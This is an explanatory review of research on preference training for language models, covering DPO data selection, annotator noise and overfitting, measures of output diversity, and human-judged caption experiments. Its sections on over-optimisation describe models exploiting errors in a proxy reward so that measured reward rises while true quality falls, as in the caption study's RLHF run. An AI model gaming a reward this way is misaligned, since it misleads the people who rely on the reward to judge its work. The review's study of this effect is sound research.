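If Sam's request produces five equally good emails, each beats any other with probability 0.5, and the variance of these probabilities is zero. If four are equally good and the fifth has a reward 3 higher, the fifth beats each of the others with probability 0.95, and the variance is 0.082 out of a maximum of 0.25. Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's variance, so the model can learn very little from a prompt whose responses are always equally good.

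They tested the idea by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| All prompts | 36.4% | 32.5% | 28.8% |
| The 10% with the highest variance | 37.0% | 34.3% | 30.3% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each of its win rates has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. The two trained models are therefore roughly tied, which would still mean a 90% saving in labels. It is unclear how much of that saving comes from the selection, because this comparison has no randomly chosen tenth and much of UltraFeedback may be redundant. When Guo and colleagues compared halves of two datasets, the high-variance half beat a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on the length-corrected score.

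The selection also depends on a reward model that already predicts fairly well what people like. Guo and colleagues describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but *When Data is the Algorithm* describes them as based on GPT-4's ratings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many human labels DPO would need.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, select pairs without using a reward model. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the shortfall between a DPO-trained model and the best possible one is at most proportional to

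$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled pairs. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction of change in the weights, and $I$ measures how much each direction affects the output. The dagger marks a form of matrix inverse, and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Choosing pairs that halve the trace lowers this limit as much as doubling the number of labels. If the two texts in each of Sam's pairs differ only in length, his labels won't show which greetings he prefers, however many pairs he labels.

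In their smallest experiment with a language model, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 175 of 1,000 possible comparisons. In a larger one, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on 80,400 or 96,480 of 160,800 pairs of assistant responses. In both experiments, pairs selected by their method gave better results than the same number of arbitrary pairs. In simulations, results were poor when they mostly compared the responses that the starting model was most likely to write. These experiments show that selection helps when the number of pairs is fixed, but they do not establish how many pairs are needed.

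### Curating a large mixture

*When Data is the Algorithm* covers much larger amounts of data. It trained models on five public DPO datasets under the same settings, then combined parts of all five into a mixture called UltraMix. The first version included only pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that a reward model scored above the rejected one, and it excluded low-scoring pairs and duplicates. Later versions added back some of the discarded pairs. The models' scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

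| Training data after SFT | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO, the best single dataset | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| With more questions and reasoning | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The last step added only 3,000 pairs, many with slightly worse prompts, and still raised both averages. Strict filtering had apparently removed useful kinds of request. Training on a narrow dataset can also make a model worse at other tasks. Training Llama on code pairs alone raised its HumanEval score from 57.9% to 70.7% but lowered its score on a test of school science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%.

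In four of the five datasets, the reward model's rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. Removing the other pairs gets rid of some labelling mistakes, but it also removes genuine preferences that differ from the model's rankings. If Sam likes blunter emails than most people do, this filter could discard the pairs that show it.

The number of pairs DPO needs depends on what the model has to learn. For general chat, about 6,000 well-chosen prompts worked as well as 60,000, while UltraMix still benefited from extra data at 190,000 pairs because it covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. DITTO needed only a few texts to learn one person's style, so neither number is a good guide for that task. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6% of the general datasets, and the benchmarks hardly test them.

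### Training longer on the same labels

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) devised a way to measure the risk of training for longer on existing labels when more cannot be collected. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to provide labels for training a second reward model, the proxy. They then optimised a language model's output against the proxy and checked it with the gold model. Pushing the proxy score too high can lower the gold score, an effect called *over-optimisation*.

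Like a separate reward model, DPO's implicit reward is an imperfect estimate based on a limited set of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so IPO's bounded target was not enough to prevent it.

The drop after the peak can be very small in a short run. The model that Guo and colleagues trained on all of UltraFeedback peaked at 36.5% on AlpacaEval partway through two passes and finished at 36.4%. Pipano and colleagues saw a much larger drop over four passes, with a beta one-tenth as large.

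Over-optimisation is different from overfitting to annotators. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the same gold model supplies the labels and the final score, so a falling score can't come from a difference in taste between annotators and new readers. It shows that training has exploited errors in the proxy's estimate of the gold model's scores.

### Careless annotators

Paid annotators usually work under some quality control, whereas users of a chatbot may click on either response just to continue. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careless ones. Each pair contains one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. If attentive users prefer the strong model's response with average probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

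$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

An attentiveness of 1 means the user always judges carefully, and 0 means every choice is a coin toss. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.98 and a user picks the strong model's response in 30 of 50 pairs. Their estimated attentiveness is $(0.6 - 0.5)/(0.98 - 0.5)$, or about 0.2. The full method also uses the pattern across all users to improve each estimate.

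Cai and Li simulated 20,000 labels, 50 from each of 400 users, and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. They then repeated the training without the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. The table shows win rates against the starting model.

| Prompts | Simulated users | All labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | One in five mostly careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
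| HelpSteer3 | One in five mostly careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

Discarding 4,000 labels helped in every case, though only slightly in the last. The filtering method needs responses from two models of different quality. When the same model wrote both responses, filtering had no effect and the win rate stayed at 59%. Removing the users who were actually least attentive would have raised it to 67%, but that is possible only in a simulation.

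A single reward model made all the attentive choices, so the users differed in how carefully they chose but not in what they preferred. With real people, the filter could misclassify a difference in taste as carelessness. If Sam likes short emails and the weak model writes shorter ones, he would often pick its drafts, and Cai and Li's method would treat his deliberate choices as random clicks.

### Testing on new people

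A model that has overfitted to its annotators agrees well with their choices on new pairs but poorly with other people's. Suppose a company trains a model on ten clients' choices. The model predicts 95% of the choices in its training data, 80% of the same clients' choices on new pairs, and 62% of ten other clients' choices on those new pairs. The drop from 95% to 80% suggests that the model memorised some pairs, and the drop from 80% to 62% suggests that it learned tastes the other clients don't share.

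Some of the second drop may be unavoidable. If the new clients often contradict themselves, no model could predict 80% of their choices. Sam's company could check this by asking them to judge some pairs twice. It would also need a reasonable number of new clients, because a thousand choices by two people are little evidence about anyone else's. When Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models, accuracy fell only slightly.

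Researchers who study language understanding have run similar tests, with mixed results. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) used datasets of questions and examples written by annotators. It held out all the work of particular annotators and found that a model could fail to generalise to their examples. In one dataset, a model could also recognise frequent contributors from their writing.

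*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) trained models that learn a separate representation of each annotator, using 70% of the annotators for training and the other 30% for testing. On most datasets with many annotators, including one about humour, accuracy fell little or not at all. On sentiment, one version of the method did much worse. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also reports separate results for familiar and new annotators, for ratings of qualities such as politeness and toxicity. These studies test models that classify or rate text, so they don't show how DPO would change what a model writes.

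Few studies seem to test DPO itself on people whose preferences were left out of training. Guo et al., Pang et al. and Han et al. scored their chat models with judge models, so their results can't show whether the models fit some groups of people better than others. Pooling people's choices can also hide a poor fit to everyone. In a toy example about the ideal temperature of coffee, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that a model fitted to two people's combined choices, as if they came from one person, may match neither person's preferences.

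*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) compares prompting with training by giving a model the same annotator's data as examples in a prompt, as a written profile, as SFT data or as preference pairs that contrast that annotator with others. The model must then reproduce the annotator's labels and explanations on new items. Because the test includes only annotators whose data the model has already received, it measures how well each method fits a known person, but not how well the result suits anyone else.

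### Learning what a crowd finds funny

One of the clearest successes for training on a particular group's taste comes from judging cartoon captions. *The New Yorker* runs a contest in which readers caption a cartoon and other readers rate the captions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, asked models which of two captions the crowd had rated higher. Easy pairs matched a top-ten caption with one ranked around 1,000th, while hard pairs matched one ranked 30th to 39th with one ranked 300th to 309th.

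One study fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. The prompted version received five examples, a persona and joke explanations from another model, o1-preview.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five human experts | 78.0% | 61.6% |
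| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The fine-tuned model matched the crowd's choices about as well as experts who know the contest professionally did. But the experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so small differences between their scores and the model's mean little. The comparison with prompting was also uneven, because the prompt contained five examples while training used 5,580 pairs. A prompt with hundreds of pairs would have been a fairer comparison, but Zhou and colleagues did not report one.

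The study used SFT to train the model to pick a caption. It did not use DPO or test whether the model could write funnier captions, and a model that is good at picking captions may not be good at writing them. The test cartoons were new, but the voters came from the same crowd, so the result doesn't show whether the model learned humour in general or only the taste of people who vote in this contest. Learning that taste would be the aim for somebody writing for those voters.

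### Whose taste gets into a prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tried nine personas, including a lawyer, a literature student and the contest's founder. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4o scored 73.5% without a persona and between 71.5% and 76.5% with one. The sampling error is about 3 points, so even the best persona may have made no real difference. With the same personas, Gemini scored between 46% and 61%, compared with 47% without one, and o3-mini's score fell from 70% to between 58% and 67%. A description of the audience may therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

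Compiled rules can also vary with the preference pairs used to produce them, as Krishnan and colleagues' erratic results on common misconceptions suggest. The variation could come from overfitting to annotators, but it could equally come from chance differences in how the model worded the rules. Repeating the procedure with pairs from the same people and then with pairs from different people would help separate the two explanations.

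Rules compiled from a few people's preferences can reflect those people's particular tastes. Findeis and colleagues intended this when they compiled personal rules for two chatbot users, but it is a fault in rules meant for everybody. Checking the rules on held-out pairs from the same annotators can't reveal a taste that all of them share but other readers don't.

The number of people judging can matter more than the number of pairs. Suppose 60% of Sam's clients prefer brisk emails, 40% prefer formal ones, and each client always chooses the same way. If he compiles rules from 20 pairs, each judged by a different client, most of the choices will favour formal emails about 13% of the time. If five clients judge four pairs each, the chance rises to 32%. Training with DPO on 1,000 pairs, 200 from each of those five clients, would carry the same 32% risk.

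## Measurements of output diversity

A model steered toward text people prefer may still write nearly the same email every time. Several studies have measured how much variety DPO and other training remove, and how much of it a prompt can restore. Their results depend partly on the measure they use.

### Three ways to measure variety

The simplest measures count the distinct word sequences of a set length, say two words, in a model's answers to one prompt, and divide by the total number of such sequences. A model that repeats its phrases gets a low score. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) points out that text length can distort this score. Long texts with many unusual words can make a set of answers look more varied than it is, and short texts with repeated words can make it look less varied.

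Other measures compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The average distance between these vectors is one measure of diversity. The *Vendi score* converts the similarities into an effective number of different texts:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

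Here $N$ is the number of texts, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities divided by $N$. The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and $N$ if they have nothing in common. For two texts with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$.

Counting word sequences can give a different estimate of diversity than comparing meanings. Suppose one model answers Sam with "The report will arrive on Thursday" and "Expect my document two days late", and another answers with "The report will arrive on Thursday" and "The report will arrive after payment". The similarity scores in the table are invented for illustration.

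| Pair of answers | Distinct two-word runs | Similarity of meaning | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same message, different words | 10 of 10 | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| Different messages, similar words | 7 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The first pair is more diverse in wording and the second in meaning. For an email to Dana, only diversity in meaning is a mistake, because every draft should give the same date.

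*Recall* and *precision* compare a model's output with a collection of human texts. To calculate recall, software embeds both sets and draws a sphere around each model-written text, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the model's other texts (another number can be used). Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of model-written texts that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the human texts. A model that writes one good story over and over could have high precision and very low recall. Both measures need many samples and a suitable human collection, which Sam is unlikely to have.

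### Why nonsense can score as diverse

A program that strings random words together would hardly ever repeat a sequence, and its texts would probably have little meaning in common. It could therefore score well on both word counts and embedding distance, because neither measures whether the text makes sense. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's output more random, which increases variety but eventually lowers quality.

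Nonsense is less likely to raise recall, because it rarely resembles human writing. But widely scattered texts have distant neighbours, so the spheres around them are large and can enclose human texts by accident.

This problem affects comparisons with base models, the usual baseline for how varied output was before training. When Peeperkorn and colleagues asked base models for stories, the models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. The researchers therefore started every story with the first 20 tokens of a human-written one. This made the comparison fairer, but the different openings also added some variety.

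### Which training stage narrows output

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2023 that RLHF made a model's summaries less diverse, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. They found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following, as Skobelev and colleagues note in their review of this work. Kirk's study used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, so it was early evidence about preference training in general, not DPO in particular.

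Peeperkorn and colleagues measured DPO's effect separately, using two older generations of OLMo models, whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They took 53 writing prompts from Reddit, each with 50 human stories, and had every model write 50 stories per prompt. Both SFT and DPO reduced diversity, but recall fell much more after DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, had little effect.

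Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the newer Olmo 3 family and found a less consistent pattern. They compared 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters: the base model and 12 that its developers trained from it along three separate paths.

- The *Think* models went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Their SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
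- The *Instruct* models went through the same three stages with different data. Their SFT began from the Think model's SFT version and used 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- The *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. The four measures of diversity were an adjusted count of distinct word sequences, embedding distance, the Vendi score, and a classifier's judgement of whether answers contradicted one another. The table shows changes in embedding distance as percentages of the base model's level, averaged over the tasks.

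| Training line | After SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93% |

DPO removed 23 points of diversity from the Instruct line and only 4 from the Think line. The Think model had less diversity before DPO, but DPO also removed a smaller share of it (11%, compared with 37% for the Instruct model). Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the earlier SFT data. They think two similar teachers had already narrowed the Think model so much that chosen and rejected responses were both close to its usual output, which left DPO little to change.

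That is plausible, but the experiment could not isolate the cause. The model lines differed in their DPO pairs as well as their SFT data, and the Instruct model's SFT stage started from a model whose outputs had already become less diverse. Changing one dataset at a time would be a better test. The results show that the amount of diversity lost to DPO varies. They are also compatible with the larger effect of DPO that Peeperkorn and colleagues found in older OLMo models, which were trained on different data and evaluated mainly by recall.

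Diversity measures disagreed on the story-writing task. Between the base model and the final Think model, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model were as diverse as 6.9 completely different ones, and 16 from either the Think or the Instruct model were as diverse as about 2.6. Yet a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons with the base model.

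Some of the fall in diversity is harmless, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another and removing them reduces variety. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers on six tasks where software could check them. Less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. No such check exists for the tone of an email, so a low diversity score there doesn't show whether training removed bad drafts or good alternatives.

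### Fine-tuning on varied human answers

Skobelev and colleagues found in September 2026 that fine-tuning can also correct a lack of variety in a model's outputs. They used SFT, not DPO, to train low-rank adapters for four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They trained the adapters on people's answers to three large social surveys and, in a separate experiment, on people's solutions to programming problems.

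The survey measure was how often two answers to the same question from the same demographic group would match. Before training, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio of the model's match rate to the human rate was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. On programming, the two Gemma models started with less variety than people and the two Qwen models with more, and training moved all four towards the human level.

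This result doesn't contradict the Olmo 3 results, because SFT reproduces whatever variety its training data have. Thousands of survey respondents disagree with one another, while two related language models often write alike, so accurate imitation should make output more varied when the data come from the respondents and less varied when they come from the models. The result also doesn't contradict the mathematics of DPO, whose loss can turn a 60/40 split among readers into a 98/2 split in the output.

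SFT is more likely to reduce diversity when the dataset is small. One Qwen model was close to the human level before training, but early in training on one survey its answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did, and it recovered only with more data. Sam has far fewer than 3,000 emails, and each is a whole text rather than a choice from a short list, as a survey answer is, so he can't assume SFT would reproduce the natural variety of his writing.

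### Annotators who prefer the familiar

Preference data can narrow a model even if every annotator judges carefully. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so conventional responses win more comparisons than their quality deserves. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

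leaving out a term that doesn't affect comparisons. The probability of a text under a base model stands in for how typical it is, and $\alpha$ measures the annotators' preference for typical text. Substituting this reward into the ideal solution that RLHF and DPO share gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so training shifts probability toward texts that were already common and away from rarer ones that are just as good. Suppose the reference model opens an email with "I hope this finds you well" ten times as often as with an equally good alternative. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the trained model uses the stock opening 100 times as often as the alternative.

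To check for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. The response that a base model found more probable still tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ with two base models were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07.

These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on log-probabilities averaged over tokens, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Familiar phrasing can be clearer, in which case annotators were right to reward it. The data show that people favour typical text, but not how much of that preference is a bias.

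### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to change the prompt so that, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. A model asked for one joke will most likely give its most typical one, but a list is likely to be varied because five identical jokes would be a strange answer.

They tested this on poems, stories and jokes with models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, collecting 30 outputs for each request. The first three columns of numbers show diversity of meaning, from 0 to 100. The last three show people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different two outputs were.

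| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Poems, rated | Stories, rated | Jokes, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Much of the gain in diversity came from asking for a list, especially with jokes. Asking for probabilities as well increased diversity further, which readers noticed most in poems and stories. Asking for several answers at once lowered quality a little, according to a judge model, but less so with larger models. Having the model reason before it answered avoided this loss in the larger models and gave the most varied output on all three tasks. A user can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones whose probability is below some threshold, such as 1%.

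The benefit of the probabilities did not carry over to a different test. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many possible answers and compared the version with probabilities with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and the version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Sam could reasonably start by asking for five different drafts and add the probabilities only if the drafts are too similar.

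### Whether examples widen output or invite copying

Examples in a prompt could show a model a wider range of acceptable text or give it something to copy. Researchers have measured both effects.

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) asked models for biographies and varied the number of examples in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models were initially less diverse than base models, but adding examples closed much of the gap. The gain levelled off after a few examples. Precision, which measures quality, also rose, so the text became more varied without getting worse.

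*How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) found the opposite when GPT-3.5 had to propose molecules that act on a given biological target. Without examples, its proposals were varied but rarely met the requirement, with success rates between 0.6% and 15% on three targets. Ten examples raised the success rate substantially, but the model repeated itself and stayed close to the structures it had been shown. Choosing the examples from ten different groups of molecules did not prevent this copying.

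Results from an old model that generated molecules are weak evidence about how a current model would write emails, and neither study tested examples of one person's style. A model may copy more when acceptable answers are rare and the examples are the only ones it has. If so, a current model that can already write emails should copy less. Even then, if five example emails shared a greeting, the model would probably use it in every draft. Using different examples for each request should help, because no single email would then influence all the drafts.

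### Training on unusual good answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss but change how they choose the pairs. The model writes many responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Their method, DivPO, then takes the most unusual of the good responses as the chosen one and the most typical of the poor responses as the rejected one, instead of pairing the best with the worst.

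A threshold sets which drafts count as good or poor. If the scores of Sam's drafts run from 2 to 12 and the threshold is 30% of that range, drafts scoring 9 or more are good and those scoring 5 or less are poor. A higher threshold puts more drafts in both groups, which favours variety over quality.

One experiment asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, more than 10% of the characters were called Astrid. The diversity figure is the number of distinct names, cities or occupations divided by the number of validly formatted answers, averaged over the three attributes.

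| Training | Diversity | Valid answers | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| DivPO, fresh pairs | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The first row overstates the untrained model's diversity, because that model gave fewer than half as many valid answers as the trained models, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The trained models can be compared with one another, and DivPO's answers were more than twice as diverse as DPO's, with almost no loss in quality.

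The trade-off between variety and reward was clearer for stories. Sets of 16 one-paragraph stories contained an average of 708 different words after ordinary DPO, compared with 766 for the untrained model. DivPO with a threshold of 30% raised the average to 814, with a reward score about 2% below DPO's. A threshold of 50% raised it to 921 and lowered the score by about 7%. Because the word counts measure only wording, it is unclear how much more varied the plots were. In the Olmo 3 stories, wording became more varied while the stories grew more alike.

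Direct Diversity Optimization, from Ko and colleagues, instead changes the loss so that several good answers stay likely. Averaged over their navigation, puzzle and shopping tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time and found 0.40 distinct successful solutions per attempt, compared with 68% and 0.31 for DPO. Their adaptation of DivPO to these tasks found 0.32 or 0.33 per attempt, little better than DPO, so DivPO's advantage may not extend far beyond the kind of writing task it was designed for.

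Sampling from DPO at a higher temperature gave nearly as much variety as the new loss, though the new loss had a clearly higher success rate. When Ko and colleagues raised DPO's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, its score for distinct solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.39, while its success rate fell only from 68% to 67%.

Other remedies change the SFT data or the reward. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) creates training texts by combining a base model with its tuned version, then trains one model to switch between the two ways of writing. It made stories more varied in five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with no reported loss of quality. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that reward novelty and surprise directly, or that give unusual answers more weight in the loss.

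### Loss, data and starting model

The DPO loss can reduce variety even when annotators don't prefer one valid answer over another. In the experiment with invented characters, the pairs for ordinary DPO contrasted valid answers with invalid ones, so they didn't deliberately favour any name. Diversity still fell to 8.5% when the model repeatedly generated new pairs for its own training. Lanchantin and colleagues point to a feedback loop in which, as the model becomes less varied, so does the training data it produces.

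Ko and colleagues trained every method on the same collection of successful and failed attempts, so their comparison is further evidence of the loss's effect on diversity. Before preference training, the model found 0.36 distinct solutions per attempt. DPO lowered this to 0.31, while their own loss raised it to 0.40.

But the same DPO loss can also make output more diverse if the preference pairs reward variety. The loss strengthens whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, and in ordinary data that is seldom variety. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) used chosen responses that each contained several differently worded answers to a question, and rejected responses that repeated nearly the same answer. After DPO with a beta of 0.1, the models' answers became more varied. The researchers wanted this variety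 because a wrong answer is hard to detect when a model gives it every time. DPO also raised diversity in a study of cartoon captions, which the next section covers.

Someone who only writes prompts still inherits any narrowing from the developer's training. A user of Olmo 3 Instruct starts with about a third of the base model's diversity of meaning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use are not enough to fix this. But they tested this only by making the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on many tasks and restored almost no variety. They did not try asking a model for several answers at once, which recovered about two thirds of a base model's diversity in Zhang and colleagues' work.

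Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the same tuned models the same story task either as a conversation or as a text to continue, and the conversation format produced less varied stories. They also tried averaging the log-probabilities of a tuned model and its base version for each next token, considering only tokens to which the tuned model assigned a high probability. This made stories from the same prompt modestly more varied in four of five models, without lowering precision. The method requires both models' token probabilities, which users of most closed models can't access, though they can still ask for five drafts.

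## Studies with human readers

Most of the results so far come from judge models or formulas that measure variety, and fewer researchers have asked people to read the output. The 16 participants in the DITTO study judged emails for their own use, and larger studies have covered cartoon captions, literary prose and advertisements. None of the larger studies compares DPO with a few-shot prompt on the same model, and their results depend heavily on who judges.

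### Training on the caption contest

*The New Yorker*'s caption contest, which Zhou and colleagues used to test how well models judge humour, can also supply data for training models to write captions. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Humor in AI*, gathered 284 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from 365 contests. Readers rate each caption as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average caption scores 1.21, and even the ten best in a contest average only 1.82.

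The researchers made preference pairs from captions for the same cartoon whose average ratings, $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$, were at least three standard deviations apart:

$$\bar r_w - \bar r_l \;\ge\; 3\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ must be the standard errors of the average ratings, because individual votes vary so much that gaps based on their standard deviations would not fit on a three-point scale. Popular captions get about 820 ratings each, and those in the bottom half get about 85. If the votes have standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.4, the standard errors are 0.024 and 0.043, so a difference of 0.15 points is enough. The labels are therefore reliable, but the chosen caption may be only slightly funnier than the rejected one.

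Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on 1,000 pairs from each training contest, about 267,000 in all, and kept 91 other cartoons for testing. Each system wrote ten captions per cartoon. GPT-4 Turbo compared each group of ten with a group of ten captions from human contestants. In a separate test, GPT-4o picked the funniest caption from each group and compared those two. Both judges were given five example comparisons in their prompts and had no other training for the task. The first three columns of figures are win rates.

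| Writer | All ten, against the human top ten | Best caption, against the human top ten | Best caption, against middle-ranked entries | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instructions only | 4.95% | 1.65% | 12.64% | 0.535 |
| Best ten of 50, by reward model | 6.59% | 1.65% | 10.44% | 0.487 |
| SFT | 3.85% | 0.55% | 8.24% | 0.581 |
| RLHF | 8.79% | 2.20% | 13.19% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 9.34% | 10.44% | 30.22% | 0.708 |
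| GPT-4o, instructions only | 44.51% | 42.86% | 79.67% | 0.579 |
| Claude 3 Opus, instructions only | 54.40% | 40.11% | 79.67% | 0.681 |

DPO was the only training method that clearly improved Mistral's best captions. Its gain against the human top ten was eight of the 91 cartoons. Zhang and colleagues chose their training settings by the judges' verdicts and split the contests into training and test sets with no validation set, so the trained models' scores may be slightly too high.

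GPT-4o did far better than the DPO model, but it is also a much stronger model, so the comparison is weak evidence about prompting as a method. The study did not test Mistral with a few-shot prompt for writing captions, but it does roughly show how instructions affected the model. The usual prompt included instructions to act as a sophisticated reader of the magazine and look for absurd details, while the DPO model received only a description of the cartoon. When GPT-4 Turbo compared whole groups with middle-ranked entries, untrained Mistral won 17.0% of the time with the bare description and 25.8% with the instructions. DPO reached 31.3% with the bare description. The instructions therefore achieved more than half of DPO's gain on that measure, though much less on the best-caption measure.

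SFT made the captions worse, probably because it taught the model to imitate any of the top 1,000 entries, most of which are not very funny. RLHF clearly over-optimised the reward. Over 50 updates the average reward rose from 0.006 to 0.259, but the win rate against middle-ranked entries rose from 17.0% to 24.7% after ten updates and then fell to 5.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that small changes of wording can ruin a joke, and that the reward model scores captions inaccurately when they differ from its training data. DPO may have avoided over-optimisation because it trained only on captions that people had written and rated.

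### The same captions before three kinds of judge

In this study, six crowd workers and a former cartoon editor of the magazine compared Claude 3 Opus's captions with the top ten human captions. The same kinds of judge also compared the top ten with captions ranked around 1,000th, to test how well they agreed with the contest's voters. None of the judges saw the DPO model's captions.

| Judge | Chose the top ten over entries ranked about 1,000th | Chose Claude's captions over the top ten |
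|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.5% | 54.4% |
| Crowd workers | about 58% | 35.4% |
| Former editor | 94.3% | 1.6% |

When people had written all the captions, the judge model agreed with the voters more closely than the crowd workers did. But it slightly preferred Claude's captions to the best human ones, while the editor almost never preferred Claude's. Evidently, a judge model can agree with people about human writing and still disagree with them about text written by a model.

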